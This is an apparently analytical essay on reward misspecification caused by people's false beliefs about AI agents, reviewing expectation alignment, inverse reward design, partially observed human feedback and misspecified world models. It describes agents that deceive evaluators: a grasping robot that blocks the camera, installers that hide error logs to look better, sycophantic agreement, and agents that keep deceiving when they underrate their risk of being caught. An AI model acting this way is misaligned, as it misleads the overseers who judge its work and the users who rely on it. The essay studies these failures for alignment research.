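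Another consequence is that a person can't misspecify a reward if their human model is correct and they correctly predict which policies are optimal. If Dᴴ equals Dᴿ, a reward that works in one works in the other. This follows from the definitions, so it needs no evidence about people.

### When no single reward works in both models

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that for some pairs of domains and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. Their proof uses the two-switch example. In their version, nothing happens after the press, so a reward function consists of two numbers, *a* for pressing the left switch and *b* for pressing the right.

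In the human model the right switch is safe, so a human-sufficient reward needs *b* > *a*. In the agent model the left switch is safe, so the reward avoids misspecification only if *a* > *b*. No values of *a* and *b* meet both conditions. Setting *a* = *b* doesn't help either. If the person believes the agent would break the tie by pressing right, the reward would be human-sufficient, but in the agent model both presses would be optimal, and one of them leads to the unsafe state.

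As in our earlier version, the agent now stays in its end state and collects rewards there. The person gives a reward of 1 for every step in the safe state and 0 for everything else.

| | Value of pressing left | Value of pressing right | Optimal policy leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model | 0 | 9 | Safe state |
| Agent model | 9 | 0 | Safe state |

This reward is human-sufficient and isn't misspecified.

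The impossibility in the switches example therefore depends on a rule that rewards can attach only to presses. This rule is odd for this purpose because the expectations are about states.

Sreedharan and Mechergui had sketched a different proof, in which the agent can go to either of two places, but the route to one is slippery. Suppose a robot should reach platform A or platform B and never fall into a pit. The person believes that the route to B drops the robot into the pit 10% of the time, but the route to A actually does. Rewarding only A works in the human model, and rewarding only B works in the agent model. But a reward of 1 for either platform and −100 for the pit works in both. In each model, the safe route is then worth 1 and the slippery route is worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1.

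This remedy is quite general. It works in finite models whenever the person wants the agent to reach one goal state and avoid certain others, and both models contain a policy that does so. The goal gets a reward of 1, and each forbidden state gets a penalty large enough to outweigh anything a deterministic policy that enters those states could gain at the goal. Such a penalty exists because a finite model has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest nonzero frequency with which any of them enters the forbidden states. Every optimal policy then avoids the forbidden states and reaches the goal in both models. The paper's experiments use expectations of this kind, with rewards on states, so the problem in the theorem needn't arise in them.

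The problem can still arise with other expectations. Suppose someone wants a robot to spend between 30% and 50% of its time upstairs. They believe it would be upstairs 40% of the time on its slow setting and 10% on its fast setting, but the real figures are 80% and 40%. If rewards depend only on where the robot is, the person has to reward being upstairs for the robot in their model to choose the slow setting. The real robot should choose the fast setting, which requires a penalty for being upstairs, so no reward based only on location produces the desired behaviour both in the person's model and in reality.

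Even here, a richer reward function could work. Penalties of 10 for each step upstairs and 3.3 for each use of the fast setting lead to the slow setting in the human model and the fast one in reality, which gives 40% in both cases. However, only someone who knew both models would think of those numbers.

### Is there still a true reward?

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude from the theorem that it no longer makes sense to speak of a true reward. As far as the person who wrote the reward can tell, it is the true one, because in their own model it produces exactly the behaviour they want.

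The theorem shows only that a reward function can't always express a person's expectations in a way that stays correct when the model changes. The framework still has a fixed standard for judging outcomes, because it evaluates every policy by Eᴴ in the real domain, whatever the person believes. The true reward played this role in earlier models. For the switches and the platforms, we can even turn Eᴴ into a reward function that is correct in both models, and it seems natural to call that function the true reward.

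Expectations do not always carry over from one model to another, contrary to what Mechergui and Sreedharan say. Suppose someone expects a robot to keep off a corridor only because they wrongly believe that the floor is wet. A policy that avoids the corridor satisfies the expectation, but the person gains nothing. Expectations carry over safely when they describe what the person ultimately wants, but an expectation about how to achieve it can be as mistaken as a reward function.

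Inverse reward design looks for one reward function that fits both the environment the designer had in mind and the real one. It can solve the switch problem, so Mechergui and Sreedharan go too far when they also take the theorem to rule it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the inference relative to an intended decision problem, and the human model can serve as that problem. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out, the true rewards also don't have to be of the same type as the rewards the designer can write, so the designer can reward presses while caring about end states.

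Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want the safe state or the other one, and that the state they want is worth 1 per step. The person could have rewarded either switch. In the human model, pressing right earns 9 if the person wants the safe state and 0 if they don't. If the robot treats the person's choice of reward as noisily rational with β = 1, a reward for the right switch makes it 99.99% sure that the person wants the safe state. It then plans with the real wiring and presses left.

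Inverse reward design in its usual form lacks a model of the human that includes false beliefs. *Expectation Alignment* assumes that the agent already has such a model.

### Working back from the reward to the expectations

The paper's algorithm handles two kinds of expectation, that the agent will visit certain goal states (x(s) > 0) and that it will stay out of certain forbidden states (x(s) = 0). The algorithm assumes that the person correctly works out which policies are optimal in the human model and wants all of them to meet the expectations.

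The agent knows Dᴴ, Dᴿ and the stated reward, but not which states are goals or forbidden. It could guess that states with high rewards are goals and states with low rewards are forbidden, but people also reward steps towards a goal, and they don't penalise states they think the agent can't reach.

The agent instead looks at the behaviour that the reward would produce in the human model. If some optimal policy there enters a state, the state can't be forbidden, or the person wouldn't have accepted the reward. If some optimal policy misses a state, the state can't be a goal. This leaves two lists:

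- candidate forbidden states, which no optimal policy in the human model visits
- candidate goal states, which every optimal policy in the human model visits

The agent builds both lists by solving linear programs. Let V* be the best achievable value in the human model. To test whether state sᵢ might be forbidden, the agent maximises x(sᵢ) over the frequencies that are possible in the human model and earn V*. If the maximum is zero, sᵢ goes on the forbidden list. To test whether sᵢ might be a goal, the agent looks for such frequencies with x(sᵢ) = 0. If there are none, sᵢ goes on the goal list.

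The lists contain every real goal and forbidden state, along with many states the person doesn't care about. A state the person thinks is out of reach is always on the forbidden list, so the agent won't enter it without asking.

Next, the agent switches to its own model and tries to satisfy both lists at once. It gives each candidate a variable d ≥ 0 that measures how far its plan falls short, and solves

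minimise Σ d, with x(s) = d for candidate forbidden states and x(s) + d ≥ ε for candidate goals

where ε is a small positive number and the frequencies x have to be possible in Dᴿ. If every d is zero, the agent follows the resulting policy. Otherwise it asks the user about the states whose d is positive. Conditions that the user confirms become strict requirements, the agent drops the others, and it solves the program again.

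(As Sreedharan and Mechergui print it, the program has 0 in place of ε. The condition for goals is then always true, and the agent would never have a reason to visit them.)

In the switch example, the agent does not need to ask the person any questions. The person has written a reward of 10 for pressing right. In the human model, the only optimal policy is to press right, which leads to the safe state, so the safe state is a candidate goal and the unsafe state is a candidate forbidden state. In the agent model, pressing left reaches the safe state and avoids the unsafe one.

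A second example does need questions. Someone wants a robot to go to the kitchen and expects it to go through the hall. They know about a longer route through the garden and the study, and they don't think the robot can use the moving walkway. In fact, the hall is blocked and the robot can use the walkway. The hall and the kitchen are candidate goals, and the walkway, garden and study are candidate forbidden states.

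The robot can't pass through the hall on any route. Taking the walkway adds 0.9 to the total shortfall, while the garden and study together add 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The robot therefore plans to take the walkway. It first asks the user whether it has to visit the hall and whether the walkway is off limits. If the user says no to both, it sets off. If the walkway is off limits, it asks about the garden and the study.

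The program minimises discounted frequencies, so it doesn't always minimise the number of questions. A route that crosses one doubtful square at step 1 adds 0.9 to the total. A route that crosses two, at steps 10 and 11, adds only 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66, so the robot takes it and asks two questions where one might have been enough. The program also doesn't favour efficient behaviour. Once every d is zero, the stated reward no longer affects the score, so a direct route and a pointless detour score the same.

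### Tests on grids

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. In each, the robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares. The simulated person's model of the world differed slightly from the real one. For example, the person didn't know about a moving walkway, or was wrong about where obstacles or puddles were, which doors the robot could use, or which paths through a maze were open. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind. Its last column is for a simplified version of inverse reward design.

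| World | Grid | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by simplified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

On the smallest grids, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 3 questions on average. Even in the walkway world, where it averaged 14.25, the questions concerned only about 12% of the 121 squares. The two researchers say they used five random versions of each grid, but five whole numbers can't average 14.25, so some of the averages must cover a different number of runs.

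The number of squares is a lenient baseline, because the algorithm never needs to query squares that aren't on its lists. A comparison with an agent that queried the same candidates in random order would have shown how much the linear program contributes.

The competing query method was minimax-regret querying, which Zhang, Durfee and Singh introduced in 2018. It chooses questions that limit the worst possible regret. To do this, it first finds every policy that could be best, depending on the user's answers. The number of such policies can grow exponentially, and the method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes each.

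Sreedharan and Mechergui set the method to assume that every feature of the world might matter to the user, which is the hardest case for it. But it failed even on 3-by-3 mazes. If each square counts as one feature, there are only 512 possible sets of allowed squares, and half an hour should have been enough to try them all. The failure may be due as much to the implementation as to the method.

The comparison with inverse reward design is less fair because it uses a simplified version that leaves out the original method's inference and cautious planning. This version gives every candidate goal a high reward and every candidate forbidden state a negative one, then maximises the total.

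This treats every square on the way to the goal as valuable in itself. Every policy visits the start square, so it is always a candidate goal, and a robot that can stay put may have no reason to leave it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method could also make mistakes here, but nothing in their paper suggests it would make this one.

The simplified version also can't ask questions, while the algorithm gets a correct answer to every question it asks. Sreedharan and Mechergui say that inverse reward design doesn't support queries, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* added them in 2018 by having the agent ask the designer to choose between reward functions. The algorithm's policies never violate an expectation, but its assumptions guarantee this. The violations in the last column show that an agent shouldn't act on the candidate lists without asking, but they aren't evidence about inverse reward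 design.

### How could the agent know what the person believes?

The guarantee requires the agent to have the correct model of the human, and a wrong model can lead to serious harm. Suppose the robot assumes that the person knows how the switches are wired. It then interprets the reward for pressing right as a request for the unsafe state. The unsafe state becomes a candidate goal, and the safe state becomes a candidate forbidden state. The robot can reach the first and avoid the second, so it presses right without asking anything.

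The agent could not have detected the mistake from the stated reward alone, because a person who wants the safe state but has confused the switches would write the same reward as a person who knows the wiring and wants the unsafe state. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs other evidence about what the person believes.

Mechergui and Sreedharan leave this to existing methods for learning people's beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Reddy and colleagues estimate how demonstrators misunderstand the effects of their actions, and Gong and Zhang infer a person's reward function and false beliefs together from that person's preferences. Both methods need demonstrations or preferences, so an agent that has only a written reward function can't use them.

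Beliefs about an agent can also change quickly. In their study, Dandekar and colleagues changed which behaviour people preferred by priming them with different ideas about what the agent could do. An accurate human model may therefore become wrong after the person reads about the robot or sees it fail.

Another option is to ask people what they are trying to do. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle. In each round the teacher showed the robot three tokens of various colours, shapes and sizes, and typed what the robot was supposed to learn from them. A language model matched this intention to a list of concepts, and the researchers compared it with what the robot had really learned. Their mismatch score is

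1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

or 1 if the robot learned nothing. Teachers who received feedback based on their intentions taught the robot better than those who received feedback on its performance or none at all.

The score is only a rough measure of what someone believes. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants to convey "different shapes and colors" but shows tokens with three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives this a score of 0.5, but its formula gives 0, because everything the robot learned was intended. The formula does not count what the teacher wrongly thought they had taught, unless the robot learned nothing. A list of intended concepts is also not a human model in Mechergui and Sreedharan's sense, which has to give the result of every action in every state.

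Some common false beliefs belong in the planning function Pᴴ rather than in Dᴴ, because they concern how the agent chooses its actions. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn by trial and error. Observers often took exploration for random behaviour and concluded that the agent wasn't learning. They seemed to judge learning by visible success. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for people who underestimate an agent's reasoning, but set the possibility aside.

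They do sketch an extension to people who predict the agent's choices imperfectly. It uses a noisy-rational choice model, in which the person expects the agent to follow policy π with probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the policy's value in the human model. The agent considers every policy whose probability is above some threshold. A state may then be forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and may be a goal if at least one visits it.

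The lists can grow quickly under this rule. Suppose the person at the switches gives a reward of 1 for every step in the safe state. In the human model, pressing right is worth 9 and pressing left 0, so with β = 0.1 the person expects the agent to press right 71% of the time. If the threshold is 50%, the lists are the same as before. If it is 20%, both policies count. Each policy visits one end state and avoids the other, so both states are on both lists and the agent has to ask.

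Finding the threshold is also hard, because the probabilities depend on the value of every possible policy. A 5-by-5 grid with four actions per square has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. The two researchers didn't test this extension.

### Later work on these limits

Starting from a set of possible human models, as Tulli and colleagues propose, would also help at the switches. If the robot allowed that the person might either know the wiring or have mixed it up, each end state would be a candidate for both lists and the robot would have to ask. But in Tulli and colleagues' tests, going from five models to ten roughly doubled the time needed to find the states that a person might consider unavoidable, from about 0.9 to 1.8 seconds.

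The guarantee from Tulli and colleagues is also stricter than the condition x(s) > 0, because it requires every path the robot might take to pass through each state the user cares about. A delivery robot that sets off for the goal once in a thousand attempts satisfies x(s) > 0. The condition x(s) = 0 can be too strict. If the floor is slippery and every route has a one-in-a-million chance of touching a forbidden square, no policy is expectation-aligned. The framework's definitions would allow a limit such as x(s) ≤ 0.01, but the algorithm cannot infer one.

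Mechergui and Sreedharan tested no human users, but later studies have put questions to real people, including one by Tulli and colleagues in 2026 and one by Merker and colleagues with a robot arm. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks about which robot movements they preferred. The researchers showed the movements in simulation because it would have been unsafe for a real robot to carry out arbitrary ones. A safety filter would have removed the bad movements, and reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour tend to overrate behaviour that people reject. The agent in *Expectation Alignment* has a similar problem, because the states it most needs to ask about are ones it may have to avoid.

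None of these studies tests whether an agent can discover an unknown human model and then use it to correct a reward function. In November 2026, Sikes and Sreedharan still gave their language models both the true model and the human one. They also describe a different approach, developed with Keren, which changes the agent's surroundings so that its behaviour matches what the user expects. For instance, rewiring the two switches to match the person's beliefs would make the reward for pressing right work as intended.

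## Feedback given under false beliefs, and agents with false models

False beliefs about an agent can also mislead people who only judge what it has done. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from people's judgements of its attempts. It instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. The evaluators wanted the right thing and didn't have to write a reward function, but they approved of these attempts because they wrongly believed the robot had grasped the object.

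### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a model of such evaluators. The return G(s) of a trajectory s (a sequence of states) is its total discounted true reward. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video from one angle or a log file. They then form a belief B(s | o), which is the probability they give to each trajectory that might lie behind it. To them, the observation is worth

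Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. They choose between observations by noisy-rational choice, using these averages in place of the true returns.

The standard training method assumes that evaluators see everything, so it credits their judgement to the trajectory that really occurred. The agent then learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong, both relative to a reference policy:

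- In deceptive inflation, the agent makes evaluators overestimate its returns by more on average, and its behaviour looks better overall.
- In overjustification, the agent makes evaluators underestimate its returns by less on average, but its true value is lower.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever training on appearances leads to the wrong policy. The theorem compares a policy that looks best but isn't with a truly best policy that looks worse, and assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The proof uses the fact that a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The first policy looks better than the second but is worse, so this difference is larger for the first policy, which must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

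In the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can use a setting that hides error messages. Suppose half of all installations succeed, and successes always appear in the log. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7, and skipping the installation 0. Installing with errors visible is then worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth −0.5.

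The evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation, because both leave the log empty. If they think there is a 10% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, they value it at −0.7, compared with −5 for a visible error. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.65, so the agent learns to do it. It would learn to install openly only if the evaluator put that chance above 71%.

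In the second example, successful installations produce no message unless the agent turns on a detailed log, which the evaluator finds tedious. Suppose 80% of installations succeed, a success is worth 6, the detailed log reduces the value of a success by 1, and a failure is worth −5 and always produces an error message. The evaluator's trust is the probability they assign to the installation having succeeded, rather than having been skipped, when the log shows no message.

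| | Install quietly | Install with detailed log | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Apparent value at 10% trust | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Apparent value at 90% trust | 3.3 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The agent installs with a detailed log when the evaluator is distrustful, which is overjustification, and skips the installation when the evaluator is trusting, which is deceptive inflation. At no level of trust does it install quietly, because a quiet installation can log an error, while skipping guarantees an empty log, which the evaluator always prefers to an error.

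Missing information alone doesn't cause these failures. Lang and colleagues point out that if evaluators knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tried to install and always hid its errors would read every empty log as a failure. But evaluators don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it.

### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

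The evaluator is wrong about what the agent did, and the training method is based on a false assumption about what the evaluator saw, so it uses another misspecified model of human choice. Lang and colleagues examine what a designer gains by correcting only the false assumption in the training method. If the designer knows B, they can look for return functions that would explain the evaluator's choices given those beliefs.

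Several return functions may fit the same choices. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set errors to be hidden, so the choices determine only an average of the returns for the two cases. A return function that gives a huge reward for success with hiding turned on, and correspondingly less for success without it, fits equally well, and an agent trained on it would hide errors. In the second example, the choices determine every difference in return that matters.

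Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in two versions of each example. Standard training found the best policy in none of the four cases, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In theory, the evaluator's choices in one of those three cases left the return function ambiguous, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

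This method requires the probability that the evaluator assigns to every possible trajectory after every observation. No one has beliefs that detailed, and no designer could write down all these probabilities for a realistic task.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works or how frightening a story is. The person's ontology is a function λ that gives the actual strength of each feature in a trajectory ξ. They care about feature i to a degree Rᵢ, and the true return is

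G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) · Rᵢ

The person can't always see the actual strengths. They score an observation o by the strengths εᵢ(o) they believe it has:

score(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ

A human belief model consists of the features, the ontology λ, the beliefs ε and any advance knowledge about what R could be. The designer is assumed to know all of this, but not R. The designer works out R from the scores and the believed strengths, then combines R with the actual strengths to get the true return.

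Lang and Forré illustrate this with code that has a security vulnerability the evaluator misses. We can reduce their example to two features, "works" and "vulnerable", and suppose the evaluator values them at 2 and −8.

| Program | Actual strengths (works, vulnerable) | Believed strengths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 |
| C | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −6 |

Suppose the designer has scores only for A and B. These scores show that working is worth 2, but any value for vulnerabilities fits them, including a large positive one, because the person never thought they saw a vulnerability. Lang and Forré call the set of remaining differences in the return function the ambiguity. Assuming the person saw everything would remove the ambiguity here, but it would set the value of vulnerabilities to 0.

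Adding C removes the ambiguity. The person scores it 8 lower than A and believes the vulnerability is the only difference, so a vulnerability must be worth −8. The designer can now work out that B's true return is −6, even though the person gave it 2. Given the same three scores, the method that assumes the person sees everything would treat B and C as identical, and a least-squares fit would wrongly value a vulnerability at −4.

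A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity. If nothing is known about R in advance, the actual strengths of every possible trajectory must be a weighted sum of the believed strengths of the observations. The believed strengths of A and C, (1, 0) and (1, 1), can be combined in this way to make any pair of numbers, but those of A and B can't because they are the same.

Feedback can be complete even if the person is wrong about particular programs. C would be just as informative if it were safe and the person wrongly believed it was vulnerable, as long as the designer knew what they believed. Prior knowledge can also take the place of data. If the designer knew that this person minds a vulnerability four times as much as they value a working program, the score for A alone would be enough. And if the agent could not write a vulnerable program, not knowing the value of vulnerabilities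 would do no harm.

These results assume that people can score observations directly. If people instead chose between programs, their choices would reveal only differences in value. Choices between A and C would still show that a vulnerability lowers a program's value by 8, but because all three programs work, no choice among them would show how much value working adds.

### Covering a belief model nobody knows

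Designers don't know which features people use or what people believe about each one. Lang and Forré therefore look for a substitute model that covers the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any values the person might have, some values in the substitute produce the same true returns and the same scores. They prove that if a covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce the person's scores give the correct return for every trajectory.

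For example, a designer might split vulnerabilities into leaked passwords and unchecked inputs, while the person treats them as one category. The finer model covers the person's if its believed strengths for the two kinds add up to what the person believes about vulnerabilities in general. Giving both kinds a value of −8 then makes the finer model give the same results as the person's.

But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and often more. If the person noticed a leaked password in C, the feedback still provides no evidence about unchecked inputs under the finer model. The designer needs another program in which the person thinks they see an unchecked input, or has to know in advance that the person dislikes both equally. Lang and Forré make the same point with a hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid, which the evaluator views from below. A model in which every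 position can have its own reward leaves an ambiguity, which disappears when the model requires rotated and mirrored positions to have equal rewards.

To build covering models in practice, Lang and Forré propose foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, called activations, and these would serve as the feature strengths. The designer would:

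1. feed the observations that people scored into a version of the model that understands them only as well as those people did
2. fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts the scores
3. apply the same weights to the activations of the full-strength model as it reads the complete trajectory.

In the example of the three programs, the weaker version would miss the vulnerability in B, as the person did, and its weights would reflect the person's dislike of vulnerabilities because of the feedback on C. The stronger version would detect the vulnerability in B and give B a lower score.

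The proposal assumes that human concepts are weighted sums of activations. As evidence that this is often true, Lang and Forré cite work on sparse autoencoders, networks that translate activations into features people can interpret. The full-strength model must also recognise whatever people care about but can't check, such as whether a long proof is correct.

Making the weaker version is the most speculative step. When people merely lack information, the designer can show the same model only what the people saw. When people lack understanding, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy saved earlier in training. But a prompt might change what the model writes without changing its activations. In earlier studies, researchers could sometimes read the truth from a model's activations even when its output was false. An earlier copy might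 have blind spots, but not necessarily the same ones as people.

Completeness is also hard to achieve at this scale. If the activations of possible trajectories vary in 5,000 independent directions, the designer needs at least 5,000 scored observations that together cover all of those directions. People must also think they see each possible kind of flaw at least sometimes.

Lang and Forré's paper is entirely theoretical and leaves testing the proposal to future work. The evidence that modelling evaluators' beliefs helps therefore comes from the four small simulations by Lang and colleagues, in which the beliefs were known exactly.

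### When the agent has the false model

So far, the false belief has been a person's or has been built into the training method. In *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the agent holds it. The agent repeatedly takes an action a and observes a consequence y, which occurs with probability Q(y | a). It doesn't know Q, and can consider only a limited family of models Q_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The agent's model of the world is misspecified if no member of the family matches Q.

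The agent repeatedly finds the θ whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions it has been taking, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility under that θ. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if taking it produces evidence that leads the agent to take it again. The economists Esponda and Pouzo introduced the concept in 2016 to study people who learn with wrong models.

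Xu and colleagues apply it first to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree with a user or correct them, and wants approval. It assumes that if agreeing earns approval with probability θ, correcting must earn it with probability 1 − θ. It can't represent a world in which users usually like both. If it agrees a fraction q of the time, and the true approval rates are p for agreeing and h for correcting, the best-fitting value is

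θ = q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − h)

The agent agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects if θ is below. The table shows this for four pairs of approval rates.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | After always agreeing, agent expects correcting to earn | After always correcting, agent expects agreeing to earn | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 40% | 20% | Keeps doing whichever it started with |
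| 30% | 40% | 70% | 60% | Switches back and forth |
| 30% | 80% | 70% | 20% | Corrects |
| 80% | 30% | 20% | 70% | Agrees |

An agent that knew the true rates would correct users in the first three rows. The misspecified agent is guaranteed to correct them only in the third row, where users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. The same mathematics applies to hallucination if we replace agreement with confident false answers and correction with true answers.

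The comparison with an agent that knows the true rates exaggerates the effect of misspecification. An agent with a correctly specified family of models could also get stuck in the first row if it never tried correcting anyone, because it would have no evidence about how users respond to correction. The harm specific to the false model occurs when the agent does experiment. Suppose it corrects users 20% of the time and sees that 80% of the corrected users approve. The best-fitting θ is still 0.52, so the agent concludes that agreeing is slightly better.

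In their model of strategic deception, an honest action earns a reward of 10, while a deceptive one earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught. Deception has a higher expected reward than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. If the true chance is 70%, the expected reward for deception is −40.

If the agent can't believe that its chance of being caught is above 10%, its estimate stops at 10% however often it is caught. At that estimate it expects deception to earn 80, so it never stops deceiving. If it can't believe the chance is below 90%, it is always honest, even if deception would never be caught. An agent that can believe anything from 10% to 60% learns by deceiving that deception earns less than honesty. But once it is honest it gets no more evidence about the risk, and the theory doesn't rule out that it will become optimistic again and go back to deceiving.

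Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should shape what an agent can believe, so that unsafe actions never seem worthwhile to it. This protection can fail if the reward for successful deception is large enough. If that reward were 2,000 instead of 100, even an agent that put the risk at 90% would expect 110 from deceiving and 10 from honesty.

### What the experiments test

Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They didn't retrain the models. At each of 50 steps, the prompt listed the model's last ten choices and what each had earned.

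In the sycophancy test, a user stated something false, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected the user. The model then received a random score of 0 or 1. The researchers varied the score probabilities for agreeing and correcting over a 10-by-10 grid. The results broadly matched the theory. The models reliably corrected users only when correcting usually scored 1 and agreeing usually scored 0. They switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both usually scored 0.

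This pattern is weak evidence about what the models believed. A model that repeats actions that have mostly scored 1 and abandons those that have mostly scored 0 would behave much the same, without assuming any link between the two scores. An experiment could separate the explanations by showing the models a record with many examples of both actions and asking them to predict each score.

In the deception test, the researchers wrote the false beliefs into the prompt. They told the overconfident agent that it put the risk of being caught below 10% and rarely changed its mind, even after failures. It kept deceiving almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. Another agent, which was told that the risk was above 90%, almost never deceived. This shows that the models act on beliefs they are instructed to hold, but it does not show that training gives any model such beliefs.

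### The same behaviour from two different faults

An agent that always agrees with users may have a misspecified objective or a misspecified model of the world. In the last row of the sycophancy table, approval is the wrong objective for a designer who wants users to hear the truth. The agent agrees because agreeing earns more approval, and a better model of the world would only make it more certain of that. In the first row, the objective favours the behaviour the designer wants, since correcting users earns approval 80% of the time. An agent that still always agrees earns it only 60% of the time, so it does worse under both the stated reward and the true one. Since its policy isn't optimal for the stated reward, its behaviour doesn't make that reward misspecified in the sense of *Expectation Alignment*.

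The two faults respond differently to changes in feedback. Raising the approval for corrections from 80% to 100% makes no difference to an agent that always agrees, because it never corrects anyone and so never observes the change. If approval for agreeing falls below 50%, the agent switches to correcting users and keeps correcting them. Changing the feedback can therefore fix an agent whose only fault was its model of the world. A designer who saw this work might wrongly conclude that the objective was at fault.

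## Whether complexity or false belief explains the failures

When an objective fails, it is often unclear whether the person wanted too many things to state or held a false belief about the agent. These two explanations are easiest to compare in examples where only one cause is present.

### Two house-sitting robots

Suppose Ruth and Omar each leave a robot in charge of their house for a week.

Ruth knows exactly what her robot can do and how it will respond to any objective. She cares about thirty things, each worth 1 to her. Twenty are jobs, such as watering the plants, and ten are things the robot should leave as they are, such as the papers on her desk. She writes a reward that covers all twenty jobs but runs out of time before she can add the other ten things. The robot earns 1 for doing a job normally and 1.1 for doing it thoroughly. For every two jobs it does thoroughly, it disturbs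 one of the ten things.

| Robot's behaviour | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Does every job normally | 20 | 30 |
| Does every job thoroughly | 22 | 22 |

The robot does every job thoroughly. Ruth foresaw this, but 22 is better than 10, so she left it switched on.

Omar's only goal is to keep his cat indoors. He rewards his robot for using its night mode because he believes night mode locks the cat flap. It actually unlocks the flap, and the cat gets out.

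If we compare only the stated reward with the true one, the two houses look alike. In each, some change in behaviour raises the stated reward and lowers the true one, so both pairs of rewards are hackable.

The models of omitted attributes fit only Ruth's house. Her objective leaves out ten things that compete with what it includes, and all ten end up at their minimum. Omar's objective rewards something he doesn't care about, rather than some of the things he values.

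Measuring information also works better for Ruth's case than for Omar's. If her robot starts with no idea which of the thirty things she cares about, covering twenty of them conveys 20 of the 30 bits it needs. Omar has only one bit to convey, whether he wants the flap locked. His reward conveys that bit fully, because with his beliefs he would have penalised night mode if he had wanted the flap unlocked. Mutual information is just as high for an objective that is always reversed as for one that is always right. Omar's robot has all the information it needs about his wishes, but it can't interpret it without knowing his beliefs.

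The definition of a misspecified reward in *Expectation Alignment* covers only Omar's reward, which would work if his beliefs were true. Ruth never expected her reward to produce everything she wanted, so it doesn't meet the definition's requirement that a reward be human-sufficient.

An objective can therefore fail without any false belief, and it can fail even when the person's wishes are as simple as possible. Most real failures probably involve both complex wishes and false beliefs. Correcting a false belief can also make the list of wishes longer. If Ruth had thought that her robot couldn't reach the desk, she would have had no reason to mention the papers. Once she learned that it could, she would have had to add them to her list.

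### Rewriting one account as the other

As with the confused switches, we can rewrite Omar's failure as a proxy error once we fix the agent model, in which night mode unlocks the flap. The reward he wrote gives 1 for using night mode, and the true reward gives 1 for not using it. The same method works for any false belief about the agent, as long as some reward function captures what the person wants.

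The rewritten version gives the right regret, but it no longer helps us predict Omar's next mistake. When he wants the cat to go out, he will switch night mode off, which locks the cat in. If we describe this and his earlier mistake only as proxy errors, they seem unrelated, but both come from the same false belief, and one sentence in the manual would prevent them. If Omar had made a typing error instead, the pair of reward functions would be the same, but he would be unlikely to repeat the mistake.

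Whether we can describe Ruth's failure as a false belief depends on how broadly we define belief. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a general consensus that value misalignment comes primarily from users failing to anticipate what their specification will lead to. If every wrong prediction of behaviour counts as a false belief, then every unwelcome surprise involves one, and the belief-gap account becomes almost impossible to refute. Even this broad definition doesn't cover Ruth's case, because she predicted everything correctly.

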